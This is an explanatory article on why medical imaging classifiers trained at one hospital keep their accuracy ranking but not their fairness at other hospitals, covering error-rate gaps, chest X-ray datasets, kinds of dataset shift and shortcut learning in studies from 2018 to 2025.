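# Medical imaging AI at new hospitals: why in-distribution accuracy predicts external accuracy but not external fairness

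## Measures and datasets for comparing hospitals

A medical image classifier is a program that scores how likely an image, such as a chest radiograph, is to show a given finding. Developers usually train one on images from a single hospital and then offer it to others. Suppose they tell a second hospital that the classifier was accurate at the first, and that it made errors there about equally often in men and women, and in young and old patients. Staff at the second hospital want to know which of these properties they can expect to hold for their own patients.

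Among models trained on the same data, the most accurate at the first hospital are usually also the most accurate elsewhere, but those with the smallest differences in error between patient groups there are often not the fairest elsewhere. The central evidence is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 3,456 models on radiographs from Boston and found that accuracy carried over to outside data in every setting they tried, while fairness did so only in some.

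In-distribution (ID) data come from the training hospital, and developers set them aside for testing. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, also called external data, come from a source the model did not train on, here usually another hospital.

### From a score to an error rate

To turn a model's score into a yes-or-no result, someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the output is treated as a positive finding. The table shows invented counts for two patient groups from a model that checks for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) at one fixed threshold.

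| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with effusion | 200 | 50 |
| of whom the model misses | 40 | 15 |
| Patients without effusion | 800 | 450 |
| of whom the model wrongly flags | 80 | 27 |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | 40/200 = 20% | 15/50 = 30% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 80/800 = 10% | 27/450 = 6% |

The FNR is the share of ill patients whom the model misses, and the FPR is the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. The fairness gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups. In this example, it is 10 percentage points for the FNR and 4 for the FPR. Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, would be misleading here. It is higher in group B (nearly 92%) than in group A (88%), although the model misses ill patients 1.5 times as often in group B. Group B has few ill patients, so errors on them have little effect on its accuracy.

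The label determines which of the two gaps matters more. Yang and colleagues focused on underdiagnosis, which means calling an ill patient healthy. For a disease label such as effusion, that error is a false negative. Chest radiograph datasets also have a "No Finding" label, for which a positive output means "healthy", so the same error is a false positive. Yang and colleagues therefore compared FPRs for "No Finding" and FNRs for the diseases.

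*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined the two fairness criteria that most of this work relies on. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its output is independent of the patient's group, given the true label. For a yes-or-no label, this means that all groups have the same FNR and the same FPR. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true-positive rates, which is equivalent to equal FNRs because the true-positive rate is 1 minus the FNR.

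The model in the table fails both criteria. Suppose the developers retrain it, and in group B it now misses 10 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 63 of the 450 healthy ones. Group B's FNR falls to 20%, the same as group A's, so equal opportunity holds. But its FPR rises to 14%, compared with 10% in group A, so equalised odds still fails. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states that equalised odds implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse. Yang and colleagues refer to equalised odds, but their main results use one error rate per label, so they mostly measure departure from equal opportunity, using the FPR instead of the FNR for "No Finding".

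All these rates depend on the threshold. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients whom the model flags. A hospital can do the same only if it has labelled images of its own; otherwise it has to use the threshold that came with the product. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images from routine use come without verified diagnoses, which makes a deployed model's performance hard or impossible to assess.

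Accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. If two ill patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill patient has the higher score in five of the six ill–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

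Suppose a different scanner lowers all five scores by 0.2. Their order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.35, the model now misses one of the two ill patients it used to catch, and its FNR rises from zero to 50%. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the field's reliance on AUROC because it hides the operating point and the unequal consequences of a missed illness and a false alarm. Because of this reliance, these studies usually compare an "accuracy" measure that needs no threshold with a "fairness" measure that does.

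### Correlation across models

To find out whether a property carries over, researchers train many models on the first hospital's data and measure each of them twice. Every model becomes one point on a graph, with its ID value on the horizontal axis and its OOD value on the vertical. The Pearson correlation coefficient then measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

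Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the ID and OOD values of model i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all models. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 they have little or no linear relation.

Suppose four models have AUROCs of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 at the first hospital, and 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 at the second. The correlation between the two sets of AUROCs is 1, even though every model scores 0.10 lower at the second hospital. A high correlation means that the models' ranking carries over, but their AUROCs may still change. The last model is the best of the four at both hospitals, but its AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.76.

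Suppose the same four models have FNR gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points at the first hospital, and 9, 5, 10 and 6 points at the second. The correlation is about −0.2. A buyer at the second hospital who chose the first model for its 2-point gap would get a 9-point gap, although the second model's gap there is only 5 points. A strongly negative correlation would be worse for the buyer, because the models that looked fairest at the first hospital would tend to be among the least fair at the second.

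The value of r depends on which models are in the graph. A set that ranges from poor to excellent tends to give a higher r than a set of nearly equal models, where chance differences decide the order. Also, r is relevant to choosing among models, so a hospital with only one product on offer learns little from r alone. To predict that product's performance, the hospital would need the slope and intercept of the line for its own data.

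### Six public datasets, five sources

Nearly all the chest radiograph evidence comes from six public datasets. The figures below are from Yang and colleagues and exclude images with missing patient details.

| Dataset | Place | Images | Race labels | No Finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 357,167 | Yes | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
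| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 222,792 | Yes | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | None | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda, US | 11,582 | None | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | None | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | None | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

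The SIIM dataset is named after the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, which ran a public competition on finding pneumothorax. The society states that the competition used new annotations on public chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* also describes the dataset as a subset of the NIH's ChestX-ray14. The six datasets therefore represent five sources, and SIIM cannot serve as an external test for a model trained on NIH images. Yang and colleagues merged five of the datasets, including NIH and SIIM, into one external test collection for their Boston models, so the same image can appear in it twice, with labels from two different processes.

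Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so any result from these collections about racial fairness at a new hospital rests on comparing Boston with Stanford. Black patients make up 15.6% of MIMIC-CXR but only 5.4% of CheXpert. All the collections record age and sex, but not always reliably. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes filtering out children's films, yet 21.8% of patients are under 18 in the version that Yang and colleagues used. Either the filter let many children through or many of the recorded ages are wrong.

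The rates of each finding differ widely between datasets. "No Finding" applies to 10.0% of CheXpert and 53.8% of NIH, and effusion is more than six times as common at Stanford as in Alicante. These differences partly reflect who gets an X-ray. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) includes patients who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, along with all their other chest films from that period. CheXpert covers inpatients and outpatients at Stanford from 2002 to 2017.

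Excluding incomplete records can also change a dataset's mix of diagnoses. Nguyen and colleagues released 18,000 films, about 70% of them with no finding and about 12% with cardiomegaly. Yang and colleagues excluded films without a recorded age or sex, which left about a third. The share with no finding fell to 41.2% and the share with cardiomegaly nearly doubled, which suggests that sicker patients had more complete records.

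Labelling accounts for another part of the differences. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used software rather than radiologists to label each training image. The software searches the "Impression" section of the radiologist's report for a list of phrases and classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It labels an image "No Finding" if it classifies no disease as positive or uncertain. Some labels have many uncertain cases. Consolidation, a filling of the air spaces, is uncertain in 12.8% of studies and positive in 6.8%. The labels of MIMIC-CXR come from the same software, so the gap between its 39.8% "No Finding" and CheXpert's 10.0% probably has more to do with patients, or with how radiologists at the two hospitals write, than with the labelling rules.

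Two releases of the NIH chest X-ray dataset show that labelling alone can change recorded disease rates, since both came from the same hospital and contained mostly the same films. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) mined radiology reports for eight diseases and marked 84,312 of 108,948 images (77%) as normal. They then added six diseases and updated the text mining for ChestX-ray14, in which 60,412 of 112,120 images (54%) had no finding. The longer list explains some of the drop, but effusion was on both lists, and its share rose from 5.8% to 11.9%.

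The two collections from outside the United States relied more on people. For *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), physicians labelled 27% of the Spanish reports, and a neural network trained on those labelled the rest. For VinDr-CXR, radiologists read the X-rays directly, three for each training image and five for each test image. Automatic labels can be badly wrong. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a Boston report that the software labelled as pneumonia, although it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". They count such errors among the reasons models do worse at outside hospitals.

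### The ways hospitals differ

These differences are together called institutional shift. To distinguish its several components, let X be the image, Y the label and A the patient's group, and let P denote how often each value occurs at a given hospital.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X), the mix of images | Films differ in contrast, angle or anatomy |
| Acquisition | P(X given Y and A), through equipment or protocol | Portable machines in place of fixed ones |
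| Demographic | P(A), the mix of patients | Over-80s: 22.6% in PadChest, 0.9% in NIH |
| Label | P(Y), the overall rate of a finding | Effusion: 38.6% in CheXpert, 5.9% in PadChest |
| Prevalence | P(Y given A), the rate within a group | Effusion becomes commoner among women only |
| Annotation | How reports or films become Y | The two NIH releases |

Acquisition shift is one cause of covariate shift. For example, Bustos and colleagues explain that the heart looks larger on a chest film taken from front to back than on one taken from back to front, because it lies farther from the detector. A model with few front-to-back films in its training data may mistake this effect for cardiomegaly. About a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR are portable front-to-back films, while VinDr-CXR was meant to contain no front-to-back films.

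Papers use the names of these shifts differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "covariate shift" strictly, to mean that P(X) changes while P(Y given X), the relation from image to label, stays fixed. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more loosely, for any direct effect of the hospital on the images, and its "label shift" covers both disease rates and labelling practice. In other papers, "prevalence shift" often means a change in the overall disease rate.

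Hospitals rarely differ in just one respect. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that reaches some patient groups before others, which changes the images, the mix of patients and the disease rate together. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their chest datasets in both disease rates and images, overall and within patient groups. Even small differences would be statistically significant in samples this large, but many of these are not small. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four datasets a film came from using only the image, and it was almost always right.

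The kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that if a model starts to flag more patients at a new hospital, disease may be more common there, or the scanner may produce images that score higher. Each cause needs a different remedy. Recalibrating the model's output can correct for a change in disease rates, but only if nothing else has changed.

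A group's FNR is the share of its ill patients who score below the threshold, so it depends only on what the images of ill patients in that group look like. If the second hospital has twice as many elderly patients, or twice as much effusion among them, but the images of ill and healthy patients within each group look the same as before, then every FNR and FPR stays the same, and so does every fairness gap. Schrouff and colleagues state that the equalised-odds gap is unchanged if the model's inputs are independent of the hospital, given the true label and the group. Acquisition shift breaks this condition, and annotation shift can break it too, because it changes which patients count as ill. The result also assumes a fixed threshold. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on how common the disease is, so a hospital that resets its threshold to maximise F1 can change its fairness gap even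 where the condition holds.

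## 2018 to 2022: chest radiograph models that relied on the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had tested whether a radiology neural network still worked on images from another hospital. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three US institutions: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana.

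The recorded pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable films of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai was also more liberal, and counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

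The researchers trained the same standard network, DenseNet-121, on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films and on both together. They put all of each patient's films in either the training data or the test data, and used the Indiana films only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
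| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

All five external results are lower than the matching internal results. Three of the differences were statistically significant: NIH to Mount Sinai (0.750 to 0.695), Mount Sinai to NIH (0.802 to 0.717), and the pooled model to Indiana (0.931 to 0.815). The single-hospital models scored only 0.025 and 0.046 lower in Indiana. But Indiana had just 39 films with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval around the NIH model's 0.725 runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop.

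Zech and colleagues also simulated a screening programme, setting the threshold on each test set to catch at least 95% of cases. At those thresholds, the pooled model wrongly flagged 29% of films without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana, despite its score of 0.815 there.

The 0.931 is also odd because it is higher than the pooled model's score on either hospital alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai films and 0.733 for NIH films. Those separate scores are about what the single-hospital models achieved on films from their own hospitals.

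The extra accuracy comes from comparing films across hospitals. In the pooled data, many of the ill–healthy pairs that AUROC counts combine an ill patient from one hospital with a healthy patient from the other. Consider a score that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. Let a be the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of other films that do. Then

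AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b)

The first term covers pairs with the ill patient at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, which this score orders correctly. The bracket covers pairs from the same hospital, which are ties and count half. The counts for the whole collection give a of about 0.91 and b of about 0.20, so the AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a model on their test set and got 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network achieved on its own hospital's films.

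### Changing the pneumonia rate at each hospital

To test whether networks do gain from recognising the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. In the table, the "hospital alone" column shows the result of the formula above for each cohort, and the last two columns show the AUROCs of the trained networks.

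| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. As the rates moved apart, in either direction, the network's performance improved on the pooled data and worsened in Indiana.

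Bayes' rule explains the gain. Assume that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy lungs. Then

odds of pneumonia, given the film = odds of pneumonia at that hospital × L

where L says how much more often this appearance of the lungs occurs in ill patients than in healthy ones. In the first cohort, the odds before anyone looks at the lungs are 9.9/90.1, or 0.11, at Mount Sinai and 0.1/99.9, or 0.001, at the NIH. Training minimises the average error, and the way to do that here is to give a Mount Sinai film about 110 times the odds of an NIH film whose lungs look just the same. On new films from the same two hospitals this is the right thing to do, because the rates there have not changed.

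Within one hospital, the adjustment does not change AUROC because it multiplies the odds for every film by the same number, which keeps the films in the same order. This is consistent with the pooled model's unremarkable results on Mount Sinai and NIH films taken separately.

The adjustment can lower AUROC in Indiana because the films there differ from one another in how closely they resemble those of each training hospital. An Indiana film comes from neither training hospital, but its contrast or markers, for example, may resemble those of one or the other. Suppose an ill patient with L = 20 has a film that looks like one from NIH, and a healthy patient with L = 0.5 has a film that looks like one from Mount Sinai. The network puts the odds at 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 for the ill patient and 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 for the healthy one, so it ranks the healthy patient higher. If every Indiana film resembled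 Mount Sinai's to the same degree, the network would still rank the two patients correctly.

A network that can reduce its error by recognising the hospital might also learn less about lungs. The experiment can't separate this mechanism from the first.

The loss in Indiana is also less certain than the gain on pooled data. The significance tests compared each network's pooled result with its own Indiana result, and the Indiana confidence intervals for the first cohort (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap widely. The experiment shows that the extra accuracy on pooled data did not carry over to Indiana, but it only suggests that the networks became worse there.

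Among the three networks trained on the natural data, the pooled one had by far the largest drop in AUROC from internal testing to Indiana, but it also had the highest AUROC in Indiana. Its internal AUROC was inflated, so the drop exaggerates how poorly it generalised and does not show that pooling hospitals is a mistake.

### What identifies the hospital

Features like these, which predict the label in the training data without a clinical basis, are called shortcuts. A shortcut of this kind requires a visible sign of where the film came from and a link between that source and the disease.

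Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the film alone. It was right for 99.95% of test films from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the field to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

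Later work has tried to remove the obvious clues to a film's source. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) converted 100,000 frontal films from each of four datasets (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest) to the same file format and size, then cropped them to the lungs and covered the upper corners with black patches. A network still identified the source dataset with an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100, where guessing would give about 25.

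| What the network received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Film cropped to the lungs, corners covered | 99.3 |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0 |
| Cropped film, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6 |
| Cropped film, all pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

Shuffling the patches destroys the anatomy but keeps the fine texture, and it barely reduced the network's accuracy at identifying the dataset. Shuffling the pixels leaves only the distribution of brightness, yet the network still identified the dataset for well over half the films. Random changes to intensity and texture during training did little to prevent this. Dack and Dai conclude that texture and pixel intensity identify the dataset more than anatomy does. This makes the problem hard to solve by cleaning up images, because a developer can crop out a metal token, but the texture is in the same lung tissue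 that the network needs for diagnosis.

Some of that texture probably comes from the X-ray machine. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) separated the machine's effect from the hospital's by using two Spanish hospitals with the same model of Fujifilm machine. They trained a COVID-19 network on 300 films from the Fujifilm machine at the first hospital. Its AUROC was 0.098 lower on Fujifilm films from the second hospital, 0.189 lower on films from a Carestream machine there, and 0.335 lower on films from a General Electric machine, where it did no better than chance.

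The researchers mainly blame the General Electric detector, which responds linearly to exposure, while the other two respond logarithmically. That explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the experiment included only one General Electric model and each test set had only 94 films. The experiment does show that switching machines within one building can affect a network more than switching hospitals but keeping the same machine.

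The link between source and disease matters just as much. A network trained at a single hospital cannot use the hospital as a shortcut, because every training film comes from there, but it can still use differences within the hospital. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Training and testing at one hospital would not expose such a shortcut, because the training and test films would come from the same two departments.

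### COVID-19 and training sets with one disease per source

During the pandemic, few hospitals had published COVID-19 radiographs, so many research groups took these from one collection and their comparison radiographs from another. This linked source and disease even more closely than in the Mount Sinai experiment. The disease rate was 100% in one collection and 0% in the other, so a model could reach an AUROC of 1 by recognising the source alone.

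In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a network performed on films from new sources. They used 655 COVID-19 films and 1,069 films of other pneumonias, and cropped each film to the lungs to remove letters, dates and arrows. In the first experiment, they trained a network on COVID-19 films from a German hospital and pneumonia films from the NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on held-out films from those two sources and 0.38 on films from sources it had not seen.

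A score of 0.38 is worse than chance. In 62% of pairs, the network rated the patient with ordinary pneumonia as more likely to have COVID-19, so whatever it had learned to associate with the German films was more common among the patients with ordinary pneumonia at the new sources. The perfect internal score was also suspicious. Ben Ahmed and colleagues doubt that any algorithm could distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias without error using lung findings alone.

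The second experiment used sources that were as alike as possible. Both kinds of film came from the health system of Spain's Valencia region, and the same team had prepared both collections. The internal AUROC fell slightly, to 0.96, and the external one rose to 0.63. Matching the sources narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. The sources still differed in one way, because the pneumonia films dated from before the pandemic.

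Other groups had trained on worse data. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list studies whose comparison X-rays came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could do well on such data by measuring the size of the rib cage. Other studies used images copied from published articles, with no record of how they had been processed.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reached the same conclusion by examining what the networks responded to. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a network representative of dozens of published ones, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of versions. The networks appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. According to Ben Ahmed and colleagues, the method combined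 saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that drive a prediction, with networks that generate altered images. For most films, the prediction depended on regions outside the lungs. As in the Valencia experiment, accuracy still dropped when the training films came from a single region, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked. DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had used these models widely.

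DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on external data don't guarantee that a model relies on signs of disease, because a shortcut that exists at both hospitals will work at both. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube and do well at any hospital that treats its patients this way, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

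Some shortcuts appear to be shared between collections. The network that Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained on Spanish COVID-19 films recognised 88% of the COVID-19 films from a hospital in Arkansas, while the one they trained on German films recognised only 68%. The researchers suspect that the Spanish and American collections had some confounding features in common.

They also tried to repair the German–NIH network by retraining it with 80 COVID-19 films from Spain and 80 pneumonia films from CheXpert. Accuracy on those two sources improved, but heat maps of the image regions the network used were inconclusive. It may have learned features of the lungs, or only new shortcuts for the new sources.

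### The usual size of the drop

The COVID-19 results are extreme because the training sets were extreme. Two systematic reviews better show how radiology models usually perform on external data.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that reported internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Of these algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). By those thresholds, two of the three significant drops in the pneumonia study were modest, and the third, the pooled model's drop of 0.116 in Indiana, was substantial.

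Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 radiology papers from 2015 to 2019, including some on tasks such as outlining organs. In 77 of them, the internal and external results could be compared. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 lost 10% or less. The two reviews agree fairly well that a typical model loses a little performance and that between a fifth and a quarter of models lose a lot.

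These figures probably make the field look better than it is. Only 109 of the 535 papers had tested their model at an outside institution, and Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many of the published results were good both internally and externally. Yu and colleagues were also concerned about publication bias. They noted that the external test sets were usually smaller than the internal ones, which makes individual results noisy.

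A hospital would like to know in advance which models' performance will drop the most. Yu and colleagues looked for a study characteristic associated with the size of the drop and found none.

### Seven architectures and four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan repeated the exercise in 2025 with newer networks. They trained seven architectures on each of four datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest) and tested every model on all four. They used only posteroanterior (back-to-front) films to remove one known difference between hospitals. Each AUROC is an average over six labels, including "No Finding".

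The drops were much larger than the reviews would suggest. When trained on MIMIC-CXR, DenseNet161, a larger version of the network in the 2018 study, had an AUROC of 0.879 on that dataset and 0.501 on CheXpert, which is chance level, even though the same software had labelled both datasets. Across all seven architectures, models trained on PadChest scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on PadChest and between 0.53 and 0.65 on CheXpert. These drops are near the upper end of the range that Kelly and colleagues found. They may be partly due to how Rafferty and Rajan prepared the data, because the researchers discarded many films to balance the classes and matched labels between datasets by hand.

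They conclude that the pair of training and test datasets mattered more than the architecture. That holds for many pairs but not all. Among the models trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 reached 0.880, while the closely related ResNeXt101 reached only 0.543.

Results were worse at a fixed threshold. Rafferty and Rajan set each threshold on the training hospital's data and left it unchanged elsewhere, as a hospital without labelled images would have to. Most models then flagged nearly everyone. ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR, caught 99.9% of positive cases but correctly cleared only 0.1% of negative ones. Such a model would also have almost no fairness gap, because it wrongly flags nearly every healthy patient in every group. A small gap at a new hospital therefore means little unless the error rates are also acceptable.

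The labels may account for part of these drops. Two radiologists reviewed 120 films each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of the six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the dataset's label.

| | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
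| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All films | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

Overall agreement with the labels was below 60% for both radiologists on both datasets. The sample gave rare and difficult findings the same weight as common ones, so this does not mean that half of all the labels are wrong. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the films. Still, when at least one of them rejected a label, the original radiology report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 cases for MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 for CheXpert. Much of the error therefore arose when software turned reports into labels.

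A network can learn the labelling habits of its training hospital and score lower at a hospital with different habits, even if it reads the films equally well at both. Wrong labels at the new hospital also lower the measured accuracy of any model, including a perfect one. But Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels may score higher externally if a physician selected and labelled clear cases for the external test.

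### Lower levels and the order of models

Studies from 2018 to 2025 found that accuracy usually falls at a new hospital, but they did not establish whether models keep the same ranking by accuracy. Most tested one model or a few and measured how far each fell. Studies with more models also focused on whether performance held up. DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of model versions, and *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested chest X-ray models on photographs of films and in external clinical settings.

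Some of the published figures allow a rough check, and the results are not reassuring. In the experiment with altered pneumonia rates, the five networks ranked in exactly the opposite order in Indiana from their order on pooled data, and the correlation between the two sets of AUROCs is −0.96. However, this case is artificial because each network had its own training data and internal test, and the design made the shortcut more useful from one cohort to the next.

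Comparing the seven architectures is closer to a buyer's situation, because all seven had the same training data. For the models trained on CheXpert, the correlation between AUROC on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR is −0.89, and DenseNet161 ranks first on CheXpert and last on MIMIC-CXR. Across all twelve pairs of training and outside datasets, the correlation ranges from −0.90 to 0.82 and exceeds 0.5 for only one pair.

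Seven models are too few to settle the question. Rafferty and Rajan trained each one once, and many of the external AUROCs are so close to 0.5 that their order is largely chance. Two ConvNeXt architectures account for much of the negative correlation. When trained on MIMIC-CXR, they were the weakest of the seven on that dataset but scored 0.71 and 0.74 on ChestX-ray14, where the other five scored about 0.5.

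By 2021 researchers had compared many more models, mostly on ordinary photographs, and found a close linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. We can't use these studies to check even roughly whether fairness gaps follow a similar pattern. Rafferty and Rajan compared age and sex groups, but only within the dataset each model had trained on.

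## 2021: the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. The models lay almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets, mostly photographs, but not for the study's one medical dataset, which contained tissue slides from different hospitals.

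The researchers trained many models on one dataset, ranging from simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images, to modern neural networks. They varied the architecture, training settings, random seed and number of training images. They then tested each model on ID and OOD images and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

The largest group of models was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. One of the outside tests was CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 new photographs that other researchers gathered by following the original procedure as closely as they could. A standard network still loses 8 to 9 percentage points of accuracy on them. Other outside tests differed more from the training data. For example, the satellite models were trained to recognise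 land use in images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The test counted only the region where the model did worst, usually Africa.

| Training data | Outside data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
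| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. For a straight-line fit, it equals the square of the correlation r, so an R² of 0.995 corresponds to an r of 0.997, and an R² of 0.536 to an r of 0.73. The wildlife models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed a different line from the models trained from scratch. Many species have ten or fewer test images, so some of the scatter in the wildlife results is probably due to chance.

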